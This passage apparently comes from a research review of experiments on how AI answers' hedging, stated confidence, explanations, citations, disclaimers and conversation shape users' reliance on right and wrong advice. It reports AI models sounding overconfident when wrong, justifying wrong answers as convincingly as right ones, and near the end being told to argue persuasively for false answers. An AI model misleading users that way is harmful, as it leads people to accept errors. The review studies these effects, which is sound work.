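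The human baseline gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. People give a neutral adviser's estimate 37% weight and a well-described adviser's 48%. If a user's own estimate is correct and the adviser's is 20 units too high, the user ends up 7.4 units too high with the neutral adviser and 9.6 with the well-described one. The better description adds 2.2 units to the 7.4 units of error that the bad advice would have caused anyway.

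## Experiments that vary how certain the answer sounds

An assistant's title applies to everything it says, but its tone can change from one answer to the next. Expressed certainty could therefore help users pick out the wrong answers, which a title can't do. This works only if the assistant sounds less sure when it is wrong, and if users respond by rejecting the wrong answers instead of following all its advice a little less.

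### When confidence is a good clue

Confidence is a useful clue to a person's accuracy because people tend to be surer when they are right, and they show it in their words, voice and speed. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, cite earlier work in which groups decided better than individuals only when members shared how confident they were. Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of treating confident speakers as knowledgeable. The heuristic works well if the speaker is calibrated, meaning the certainty they express matches how often they are right. For example, a calibrated forecaster who is "90% sure" of each of 100 things is right about roughly 90 of them.

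Suppose a user would get 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right alone, and an assistant gets 70 right. A calibrated version of the assistant sounds sure on 50 questions and gets 45 of them right. It sounds unsure on the other 50 and gets 25 right. A user who follows the sure answers and answers the other 50 questions alone, with the same 60% accuracy, gets 45 + 30 = 75 right.

If the assistant gives the same answers but always sounds sure, the user's best policy is to follow all of them. That gives 70 correct answers, five fewer than before, because of the change in tone alone.

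Hedging on the wrong answers can leave users worse off than not hedging at all. Suppose an assistant answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and a user working alone answers 60 correctly. If the assistant sounds unsure on 50 questions chosen at random, a user who follows only the sure answers gets, on average, 35 of those right and 30 of the others. That total of 65 is lower than the 70 the user would get by following every answer.

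### How well assistants' certainty matches their accuracy

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions. The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers, with phrases such as "I think", and 11% of their right ones. About 44 of every 100 answers were wrong, and 33 of those 44 had no hedge. Someone shown a random pair of answers, one right and one wrong, would identify the wrong one 56% of the time by picking whichever sounded less certain and tossing a coin when they sounded alike.

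Sadi and colleagues also asked each question without naming its subject, for example by replacing "Geronimo" with "this chief" in a question about which tribe he belonged to. The models asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Over half the guesses were wrong. The models hedged 27% of these wrong guesses and 22% of their wrong answers to complete questions, which is not a clear difference. The instruction to answer concisely may have discouraged hedging.

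Asking a model to state its confidence as a number doesn't reliably show whether its answer is right. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, the confidence that ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 reported had no clear relation to whether they were right. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, which used medical questions, Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 came third in accuracy and first in calibration. Users therefore can't judge from a model's accuracy alone whether to believe it when it sounds sure. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may differ.

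Poor calibration comes partly from training. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Ulmer and colleagues, who found that models tend to sound helpful and decisive rather than express uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a training method that makes a model's wording match its own confidence, and it worked about as well with phrases as with numbers. Such wording still misleads users if the model's confidence is misplaced.

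### Confidence that people infer from speed and ease

An assistant can seem confident without saying that it is. Colombatto and Fleming ran seven experiments on how people judge an agent's confidence, with 52 to 113 participants in each. In the first, participants had to decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. They then watched another agent do the task and rated how confident it seemed, from 0 to 100. The agent made its choices without stating any confidence.

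Participants gave higher ratings when the agent answered faster and, if the agent chose correctly, when the pattern was easier to see. These inferences are sensible for a person, who usually slows down when a decision is hard, but less reliable for a computer, whose speed may depend on its hardware.

Participants also rated a robot as more confident than a person (54 against 46), although the same procedure had generated both agents' choices and response times. The gap persisted when the researchers removed the pictures and called one agent a computer algorithm (57 against 48). It was smaller for a quiz about the populations of countries (63 against 59), and there was no clear difference overall in a task that involved judging emotions from faces.

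The last experiment suggests why. Participants watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The researchers then made both equally accurate, but participants still rated the formerly better one as slightly more confident (59 against 55). So people infer confidence from accuracy, as well as the reverse. A user who expects an AI to be right may think its answer sounds confident, then take that confidence as new evidence that it is right, even though the impression came from their own expectation.

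One of the seven experiments measured reliance. Fifty-two participants looked for the pattern, saw the choice made by "another participant" or "a computer algorithm", and could then change their own. Colombatto and Fleming report that participants switched more often after the algorithm's advice. The size of the difference is unclear because the paper gives an overall switching rate of 30% when participant and adviser disagreed, but its estimates for the two advisers, converted from log-odds, are 61% and 87%, which cannot average to 30%.

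The experiment also can't show that apparent confidence caused participants to switch. The advice was just "left" or "right", and only the adviser's label varied. Participants may have believed that algorithms are good at spotting patterns, and this belief alone could have made the algorithm seem more confident and its advice more worth taking. Participants switched more often when their first choice was wrong, which, with only two options, means the advice to switch was right. The analysis did not test whether the algorithm label changed this difference, so the label might have made participants more likely to accept right advice, wrong advice or both.

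### Hedges attached to one answer

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that the words introducing an answer strongly affected how often people would rely on it. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These rates don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Hedges have a smaller effect when they introduce a full answer that people can check. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, based on answers that Microsoft's Copilot had given in July 2023. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open the linked sources and search the web.

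One group saw AI answers with no hedges. In a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In a third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no AI. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

Participants agreed with the AI 81% of the time when its answers had no hedges, 75% when they had first-person hedges and 78% when they had impersonal ones. Only the drop for first-person hedges was statistically significant. Participants who saw first-person hedges answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 64% for those who saw no hedges and 74% for those who had no AI.

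An exploratory analysis looked at correct and incorrect advice separately. The percentages below are from Kim and colleagues, and the last column converts them into d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier. Participants didn't give their own answer before seeing the AI's, so the figures include people who would have agreed with it anyway.

| Group and type of answer | Final answer matched right advice | Final answer matched wrong advice | d′ |
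|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (would have matched) | 77.9% | 35.3% | 1.1 |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.8 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.3 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.3 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.2 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.9 |

Within each group, a hedge lowered acceptance of both right and wrong advice. Acceptance of wrong advice fell by more percentage points, but d′, which measures how well people told right advice from wrong, stayed the same with first-person hedges and fell with impersonal ones. One would expect this pattern from hedges placed at random.

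The comparison between groups looks more favorable to hedging. People in the first-person group accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw no hedges, and they accepted correct advice no less often. This was true even for answers without a hedge. Perhaps an occasional "I'm not sure" made them check the AI's other answers too. More of them reported searching the web (27% against 19%), but that difference could be due to chance, and the researchers treated the whole breakdown as exploratory.

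The gain in accuracy also depended on the AI often being wrong. Based on the figures for single answers, a first-person hedge placed at random improves users' accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 26% of the time. The threshold for an impersonal hedge is about 44%. Users of a more accurate AI would benefit only if it hedged mainly on its wrong answers.

Current models do this only a little, so their hedges can't help much. In the 100 answers from the models that Sadi and colleagues tested, about 11 wrong answers and 6 right ones would carry a hedge. If each hedge had the same effect as the impersonal ones in the table, users would accept about 1.7 fewer wrong answers and 0.7 fewer right ones. This calculation combines two very different studies, but the result is small mainly because most wrong answers carry no hedge.

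There is only weak evidence for Kim and colleagues' conclusion that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones. The two groups did not differ clearly in agreement or accuracy, and on single answers the impersonal hedge reduced agreement more (from 85% to 71%) than the first-person hedge did (from 80% to 73%). People were less willing to use the system again after first-person hedges, probably because "I'm not sure" sounds like a weakness of the system. Participants in the first-person group more often blamed the system's limitations for the uncertainty, while those in the impersonal group more often blamed hard questions or conflicting sources.

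### Numbers and highlighted words

A number expresses confidence more precisely than a phrase. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on "fairly sure" answers 68% of the time and "pretty sure" answers 52% of the time, though it is hard to say how much surer the first phrase is than the second. Users can also compare a number with their own confidence, as they can with a stated accuracy. But according to research reviewed by Kim and colleagues, people often misread probabilities, and many prefer words. Kim and colleagues also cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that showing an AI's numerical confidence improved people's performance. Participants in the experiments by Zonca and colleagues also made some use of an adviser's stated confidence. None of these experiments compared a number with both kinds of hedge on the same answers, so there is no good basis for ranking the three.

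Another option is to mark the doubtful words inside an answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested this and two other changes to advice from GPT-4o. The 400 participants answered two LSAT logical-reasoning questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They gave a first answer, saw advice that was randomly either right or wrong, and answered again.

One group saw plain advice. A second group saw advice with highlighting on words that the model had been unlikely to produce, in strong red for those with a probability below about 37%. A third saw the argument without the final answer and had to work it out. A fourth saw a general disclaimer under every piece of advice. The table gives the results for LSAT questions on which the participant's first answer differed from the advice, again with d′ added.

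| Version of the advice | Adopted right advice | Adopted wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.3 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.4 |
| Final answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 0.5 |
| General disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.7 |

Highlighting clearly reduced acceptance of wrong advice, and so did withholding the answer. Acceptance of right advice also fell, by 14 and 8 percentage points respectively, although chance could explain those drops. The drop in use of helpful advice was clearer in the bean task. When the final number was missing, the share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. Highlighting reduced the share who adopted a helpful estimate outright from 47% to 30%.

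This kind of highlighting may mark the wrong words. A model can assign a word a low probability because several synonyms would work equally well, and a false conclusion can consist of highly probable words. Participants who saw the highlights rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

By contrast, in a newer experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at detecting its errors. Readers may have assumed the unmarked words were reliable. The difference may also come from the procedure, since Bo and colleagues made everyone commit to an answer first.

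In the same 2026 experiment, people who saw uncertainty marked on the relations stated in an answer also clicked fewer links and searched the web less. Kim and colleagues found the opposite with first-person hedges. Their participants reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. People may take a detailed display as a sign that the system has already checked the answer, whereas "I'm not sure" leaves the checking to them.

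### Disclaimers on every answer

A general disclaimer about the assistant appears whether or not a particular answer is doubtful. Like a title, it can help users spot errors only by changing how they read or check the assistant's answers.

The LSAT results in Bo and colleagues are therefore surprising. Their disclaimer told participants to verify the information because the assistant might lack context. People who saw it adopted less wrong advice and slightly more right advice. No other version did both. The rate of adopting right advice divided by the rate of adopting wrong advice rose from 1.17 with plain advice to 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = 0.04).

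That result needs replication, because it comes from two LSAT questions and was the only significant improvement among 12 comparisons on this ratio. The disclaimer brought no such improvement in the bean task, where fewer people adopted unhelpful estimates outright (21%, down from 32%), but fewer also adopted helpful ones (39%, down from 47%, a drop that could be chance). Of the three changes, the disclaimer also added the least to the time people spent on the advice, which doesn't suggest much extra checking.

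The ratio can be misleading, since it can rise just because people follow less advice. In the bean task, the same answers from the group with plain advice gave a ratio of 1.07 if any movement towards the advice counted as reliance and 1.45 if only full adoption did.

*Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on scientific information generated by AI. The type of disclaimer had no effect on how participants perceived the text, and telling them about AI's limitations instead of its strengths did not lower its credibility. These ratings don't show whether readers would have rejected a wrong answer.

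*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) makes the stronger claim that disclaimers can create overconfidence because people take them as a sign of honesty. The study collected 378 ratings from 52 people, who read short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. Participants rated how much they trusted each text and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

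The data don't support the claim. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer, and between 3.23 and 3.40 when there was one, so their answers evidently depended little on what was on the screen. The evidence for overconfidence comes from free-text comments, such as one respondent's remark that the AI was more trustworthy because it seemed aware of its limits. The "AI" texts were also about AI systems, so the study did not test disclaimers on an assistant's answers to users' questions. Nor did it give participants right and wrong advice to accept or reject.

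Todkar also varied how pushy the texts sounded. Half used phrases such as "experts recommend", "millions of people" and "don't wait". Participants trusted these texts no more than the neutral ones (3.90 versus 3.97 out of 5). Most participants were highly educated and may have recognised the phrases as sales language.

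## Experiments that vary length, explanations, sources and polish

Two answers from the same assistant can sound equally sure but differ in presentation. One says only that applications close on Friday, while the other gives the same date in two well-written paragraphs, with a reason and two links. Many people would call the second answer more fluent and expect readers to believe it more. "Fluent" here could refer to the answer's length, explanation, sources or polish, and researchers have tested some of these far more than others.

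### Easy reading as a sign of truth

Processing fluency is how easy a message feels to take in. The most common account of why it matters, set out in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, is that people learn over time that statements which are easy to process tend to be true, so they take ease as a sign of truth. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, which would explain why people rate repeated statements as truer. Clear type and easily understood speech have a similar effect without repetition.

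The best-known experiment on clear type comes from Reber and Schwarz's *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999). They showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Students judged statements in blue or red, which stood out well, true more often than those in green, yellow or light blue. The clear colours did not help them tell true from false. According to *Processing of veracity cues* (2025), readers judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones more often, whether or not they were true.

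The effect of colour was also small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Researchers have studied repetition much more, and a 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues found an effect of 0.49. It's also unclear whether consistently clear writing makes statements more believable. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes a hypothesis that a statement seems truer when it is unexpectedly easy to read after several hard ones. If that is right, an assistant that always writes clearly would gain little credibility from its clarity.

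Making text harder to read does not seem to make people think more carefully, so printing AI answers in an awkward font probably wouldn't make users more careful. The idea that it might help became popular after an experiment with 40 people, who solved more trick maths problems when the problems were hard to read. *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (Meyer and Frederick, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering more than 7,000 people. The average score was 1.43 out of 3 with easy fonts and 1.42 with hard ones. Hard fonts slowed people down slightly, but there was little sign that they reasoned more. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) found no benefit on other kinds of problem either.

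Hard-to-read fonts haven't improved memory either. *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font* cites a meta-analysis of 25 articles, with 3,135 participants, that found no effect on recall. In the experiment in *Demotivated, but still attentive*, an awkward font lowered readers' motivation without changing their comprehension. So an answer in a hard-to-read font would probably annoy users without making them check it. These results don't refute the separate finding that statements seem truer when they are easy to process, but they do remove the most obvious remedy.

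All of this concerns ease of reading, which depends on type, vocabulary and sentence structure. People also call an AI answer fluent when it is long, when its reasoning is coherent, or when headings, tables and neat references make it look polished. These properties may have different effects and causes. For example, a longer answer takes more work to read, so processing fluency gives no reason to expect people to believe it more.

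### Longer explanations

People believe longer answers more, at least when they know little about the subject. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had three language models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) answer exam or trivia questions. In the main experiment on length, 179 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, while others came with a short one of 24 to 34 words or with no reasons. The researchers separately varied how sure the model sounded, so a long explanation could be confident or doubtful.

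Short explanations raised people's confidence in the answer, and long ones raised it further, but the explanations did not help people recognise errors. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the chance that a participant had rated the right one higher was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% for guessing. The statistical analysis favoured "no difference" between long explanations and none by about four to one.

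The exam questions were so hard that participants could hardly have used the extra reasons to catch mistakes. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, and the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Someone who understands the physics might well find flaws in a long explanation that a novice would miss.

It's also hard to say why the longer explanations persuaded people. A longer explanation contains more reasons, and it may also repeat its conclusion. In one example, about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 gave its answer in the first sentence and again in the last. Readers may have responded to the reasons, to the repetition or to an impression of effort. Ease of reading is the least likely cause, since the long versions had the most text to read.

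An earlier experiment in the same paper compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigns to each possible answer. Users usually don't see these probabilities. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. Among 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations, confidence was higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time. Much of the information about reliability in the models' probabilities therefore did not reach people through the explanations.

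These participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. The choice of questions may partly explain this. Steyvers and colleagues spread the questions evenly across the models' confidence levels, so many were hard for the models, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered only about half of the set correctly. Someone used to an assistant that is usually right would overestimate its accuracy on such a set even if they weren't gullible.

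The researchers then looked only at cases in which a model's wording happened to match its internal confidence. In these cases, people were better at estimating whether the model's answers were correct, but their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate, because they didn't know what to put in place of the doubtful ones. Spotting a weak answer helps a novice only if they have something else to turn to, such as a source or a colleague.

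### Explanations for right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of sources and measured which answers people adopted, whereas Steyvers and colleagues mostly measured confidence. They began by watching 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three factual or maths questions each. Participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first reply in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong.

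Participants then tried again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or say why it might be wrong. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, though their confidence rose in 19. The few who avoided a wrong answer had mostly looked at a source. One question asked how many grains of rice end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubles on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant noticed this only after checking the sources.

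Explanations, contradictions within them, and sources came up repeatedly as reasons to rely on an answer or not. To test these, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Theta was right on half of the eight questions. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both.

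The first three columns of figures below show how often participants' final answers matched Theta's, and the d′ calculated from those rates. The last two show the share of correct final answers, first in the experiment and then as it would be if Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way.

| Theta's response | Matched right answer | Matched wrong answer | d′ | Correct, Theta right 50% | Correct, Theta right 90% |
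|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.3 | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.2 | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.2 | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.1 | 51.5% | 74.2% |

The negative values of d′ come from the choice of questions. On these questions the wrong answer seemed more plausible to most people, so they agreed with Theta more readily when it was wrong. The changes from row to row are more informative than the sign.

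An explanation made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Agreement rose by 11 points for right answers and about 5 for wrong ones, but the researchers report no reliable difference between the two increases. Sources were the only addition that helped in both cases, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of that drop, bringing agreement with wrong answers to 76.9%.

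At the AI's accuracy in the experiment, showing sources without an explanation works best. If the AI were right nine times in ten, showing both would work best, and an explanation alone would work better than sources alone. This assumes that people would treat a reliable assistant as they treated Theta, which is doubtful.

Kim and colleagues obtained the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Participants rated how well Theta's response justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. An AI's ability to give reasons for an answer is therefore very weak evidence that the answer is right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that an explanation can also be readable and persuasive but misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

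Explanations also reduced people's wish to ask more. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 28% when the wrong answer came with an explanation. In ordinary use, this drop could matter more than the change in agreement, because a follow-up question gives the assistant a chance to correct itself. Theta never replied to the questions, so the experiment can't show how often it would have corrected itself. In the think-aloud study, further questions seldom changed anyone's answer.

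### When the reasoning contradicts itself

Three of ChatGPT's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction that revealed the error, and none of the 12 for right answers did. On the Brazil question, for example, the wrong response said yes, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half.

Participants agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it didn't. This suggests that coherence somewhat affects agreement, apart from length or polish, and that at least some people read closely enough to notice a problem. Participants usually still agreed with the contradictory explanations, even though the responses were short and needed no specialist knowledge.

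The comparison for contradictions is weaker than the ones for explanations and sources, because the researchers found the contradictions in three responses instead of adding them, and those questions may have differed in other ways. No correct answer came with a contradictory explanation, so the data also can't show whether people would reject a correct answer because of a slip in its supporting details.

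Contradictions help readers spot a wrong answer only if the model contradicts itself when arguing for it. Better, more consistent prose could therefore lead people to accept more of an assistant's remaining errors, because they would no longer see contradictions in the arguments. None of these experiments tested this by comparing how users respond to mistakes from older and newer models.

### Links that nobody opens

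Theta's sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Participants clicked on a source in about a quarter of the cases that offered any. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked on a source and 24% of the time if they had sources but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may come from the kind of person who checks, or from doubts they already had.

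If most people don't open links, the presence of a link might matter more than what it leads to. Two experiments tested this with links that did not support the answer. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues built a website where 303 people each typed in ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted each reply. ChatGPT wrote the replies, which the site cut to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, as small numbers that showed a web address when they moved the mouse over them. For some participants the addresses came from a web search on the reply, and for others they came at random from earlier participants' questions.

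Participants trusted replies with citations more than replies without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. The paper reports that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 replies that had them (about 10%), where checking meant only looking at a citation's address.

Participants had less trust in the replies they checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this using a theory that defines trust as a willingness to stop monitoring someone, so checking is already a sign of distrust. But a person might also check because they are curious, find an address about an unrelated topic, and lose trust as a result. Because participants chose what to check, the data are consistent with distrust coming either before or after the check.

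Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 people representative of American adults. Participants read answers taken from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, such as gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. They rated each answer on qualities such as accuracy, believability and completeness, and said whether they would share it with a friend. Adding reference links raised both trust and willingness to share. Links that were broken, invented or otherwise invalid had the same effect as valid ones.

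Bad links reduced trust somewhat in one experiment but not in the other, perhaps because they were easier to spot in the first. The random addresses in Ding and colleagues' experiment belonged to other people's questions, so a glance could show that they had nothing to do with the topic. An invented reference for a question about vaccines can look suitable until someone opens it. This is only a guess, and the two experiments differed in many other respects, including who chose the questions.

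Both experiments show that people trust an answer more when it has links, before they know whether the links support it. Neither shows that false links make people adopt wrong answers. Both measured trust, which predicts reliance only loosely, and in Li and Aral's the text of the answer stayed the same whether its links were valid or not, so people who trusted it more were not necessarily trusting something false. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that real links can also help people reject errors, so removing links would remove the only addition that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

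Li and Aral also tested additions unrelated to whether the answer was right. In one version, a line under the answer gave the percentage of users who had supposedly found it helpful, which the researchers drew at random from 65% to 95% for some answers and from 5% to 35% for others. Participants trusted answers with low percentages less. A general explanation of how AI search works, including its strengths and weaknesses, had no effect on trust on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI.

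### Showing more of the evidence

An ordinary citation points readers to a whole document and leaves them to check the answer against it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool that does part of this checking for scientists who ask an AI about research papers. PaperTrail breaks the AI's answer into separate claims, matches them with passages in the papers, and marks unsupported claims and relevant claims that the answer left out.

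The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, one using PaperTrail and one using an interface with ordinary links to the source passages. Their trust in the language model was lower after using PaperTrail, at 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22. Their reliance, measured by how much of the original text survived the editing, did not clearly change. On a scale where 1 means no changes, it was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links.

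Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning the new interface, which participants found less usable, took up attention that would otherwise have gone into editing. They also suggest that the interface's openness may have reassured people about the system as a whole, or made some users more trusting and others less, so that the changes cancelled out. With 26 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate change in editing.

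A more basic problem is that the amount of surviving text measures how much people edited and is a poor guide to whether they caught the errors. Someone who corrects the one false number in a draft and leaves the rest alone scores close to 1, while someone who rewrites every sentence for style but keeps the false number scores far lower. PaperTrail's users might have made better corrections without making more of them, and the published comparison would not show it.

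*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* has a cleaner measure because each of its cases has a right answer. In it, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the cars. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict. Others also saw what it had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone, or read explanations, or did both.

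The share of appropriate decisions rose from 61.8% with the bare verdict to 66.9% with the full version. Participants who saw the full version followed right advice more often (77.4%, up from 67.8%), but also wrong advice (64.6%, up from 56.2%). These rates give a d′, which measures how well people told right advice from wrong, of about 0.3 for the bare verdict and 0.4 for the full version. Appropriate decisions therefore rose mainly because people agreed more with an AI that was usually right. At these rates, the full version would help only if the AI was right more than about 47% of the time.

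Seeing separate verdicts from the photographs and the technical details made participants follow the AI more when the two agreed, but had no apparent effect when they disagreed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* calls this indiscriminate adherence. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often in both situations, so agreement was no sign of accuracy in this experiment. In practice, an AI whose sources of information conflict may well be wrong more often, and a careful user could benefit from seeing the conflict. But since these participants did not respond to it, other users might also ignore it even when it is useful.

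### Explanations across many studies

These experiments could be unlucky cases. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) collected 74 studies that compared people working with an AI against the people alone and the AI alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI gave explanations did not account for the differences between studies.

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same studies to see whether participants were told the correct answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave this feedback. When participants had explanations but no feedback, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When participants had both, the combination did better by 0.30 standard deviations, although the true difference could be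 zero.

Feedback might matter because someone who sees an explanation and then learns whether the answer was right can gradually find out what the AI's bad explanations look like. Without feedback, they can judge only whether the explanation sounds convincing, and Kim and colleagues' participants found explanations for wrong answers just as convincing as those for right answers.

The evidence does not fully support the paper's conclusion that explanations help "only when" people can learn from feedback. None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have had easier tasks or more motivated participants. Only 24 of the 370 results came from people who had both explanations and feedback. However, Berger, Burton and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis accounting for other features of the studies. If they are right, ordinary users of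 chat assistants are unlikely to benefit much from explanations, because they often find out late, or never, that an answer was wrong.

### Good prose and layout on their own

None of these experiments took one AI answer and changed only how well it was written or laid out. Kim and colleagues deliberately removed such differences by asking ChatGPT for a single paragraph of no more than 180 words, because its normal replies to their questions ran from 48 to 213 words, some with bullet points and others with several paragraphs. Steyvers and colleagues changed the amount of reasoning along with the number of words. Li and Aral kept the text fixed and added things around it.

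The claim that people rely on AI answers because they are well written therefore rests mainly on inference from older work on fonts, colours and repeated statements. Little of that work concerns advice. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a 2017 review, found 30 experiments, five of them on health care. One experiment close to advice gave people exercise instructions in a clear or an unclear font. Those who read the unclear font expected the exercise to take more time and skill, and were less willing to do it. The font changed how hard the exercise seemed, which could affect willingness even if nobody doubted the advice. People might likewise follow an assistant's clear instructions because the steps look easy to carry out.

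Researchers could easily test the effect of polish directly by giving people the same claims, reasons and links in the same number of words, once in clean prose and once in clumsy prose, with some answers right and others wrong. A second comparison could set plain paragraphs against headings and bullet points. The experiments on colour suggest that people would accept the better-written answers slightly more often, whether those answers were right or wrong. But clean prose also makes an argument easier to follow, which might help readers who know the subject find mistakes. Anthropic's data on polished documents and code can't show which effect is larger, because they come from real work, where nobody assigned the polish at random.

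## Experiments that vary conversation, voice and timing

In the experiments described so far, the AI's answer was complete before the user reacted to it. In a conversation, the assistant can respond to that reaction. If a user objects that a notice gave the deadline as Monday, the assistant might explain that Monday was last year's deadline, or it might apologize and give a new date. It can also choose reasons that fit the user's beliefs, flatter the user, and create social presence, the impression of dealing with an intelligent being.

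Conversation could help users tell correct advice from incorrect advice, because questioning a wrong argument may expose its flaws. But a user who half remembers a good reason for doubt may drop it when the assistant replies smoothly, and a capable model can do that even when its answer is wrong. Flattery and social presence don't indicate whether an answer is right, so one would expect them to make people accept more advice, both correct and incorrect.

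In politics, at least, conversation persuades more than a fixed text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), some British adults chatted with a language model and others read a 200-word message from it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, a difference of about 3 to 4 percentage points. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no clear advantage for conversation, but it compared only four interactive studies with eight that used single messages. Political opinions have no correct answers, so this work can't show how conversation affects people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

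### Advisers with a track record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, first asked participants 30 two-choice questions that had correct answers, covering physics, probability, logic and general facts. One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. In the first experiment, they got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

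Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was usually a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, even when the answer was false.

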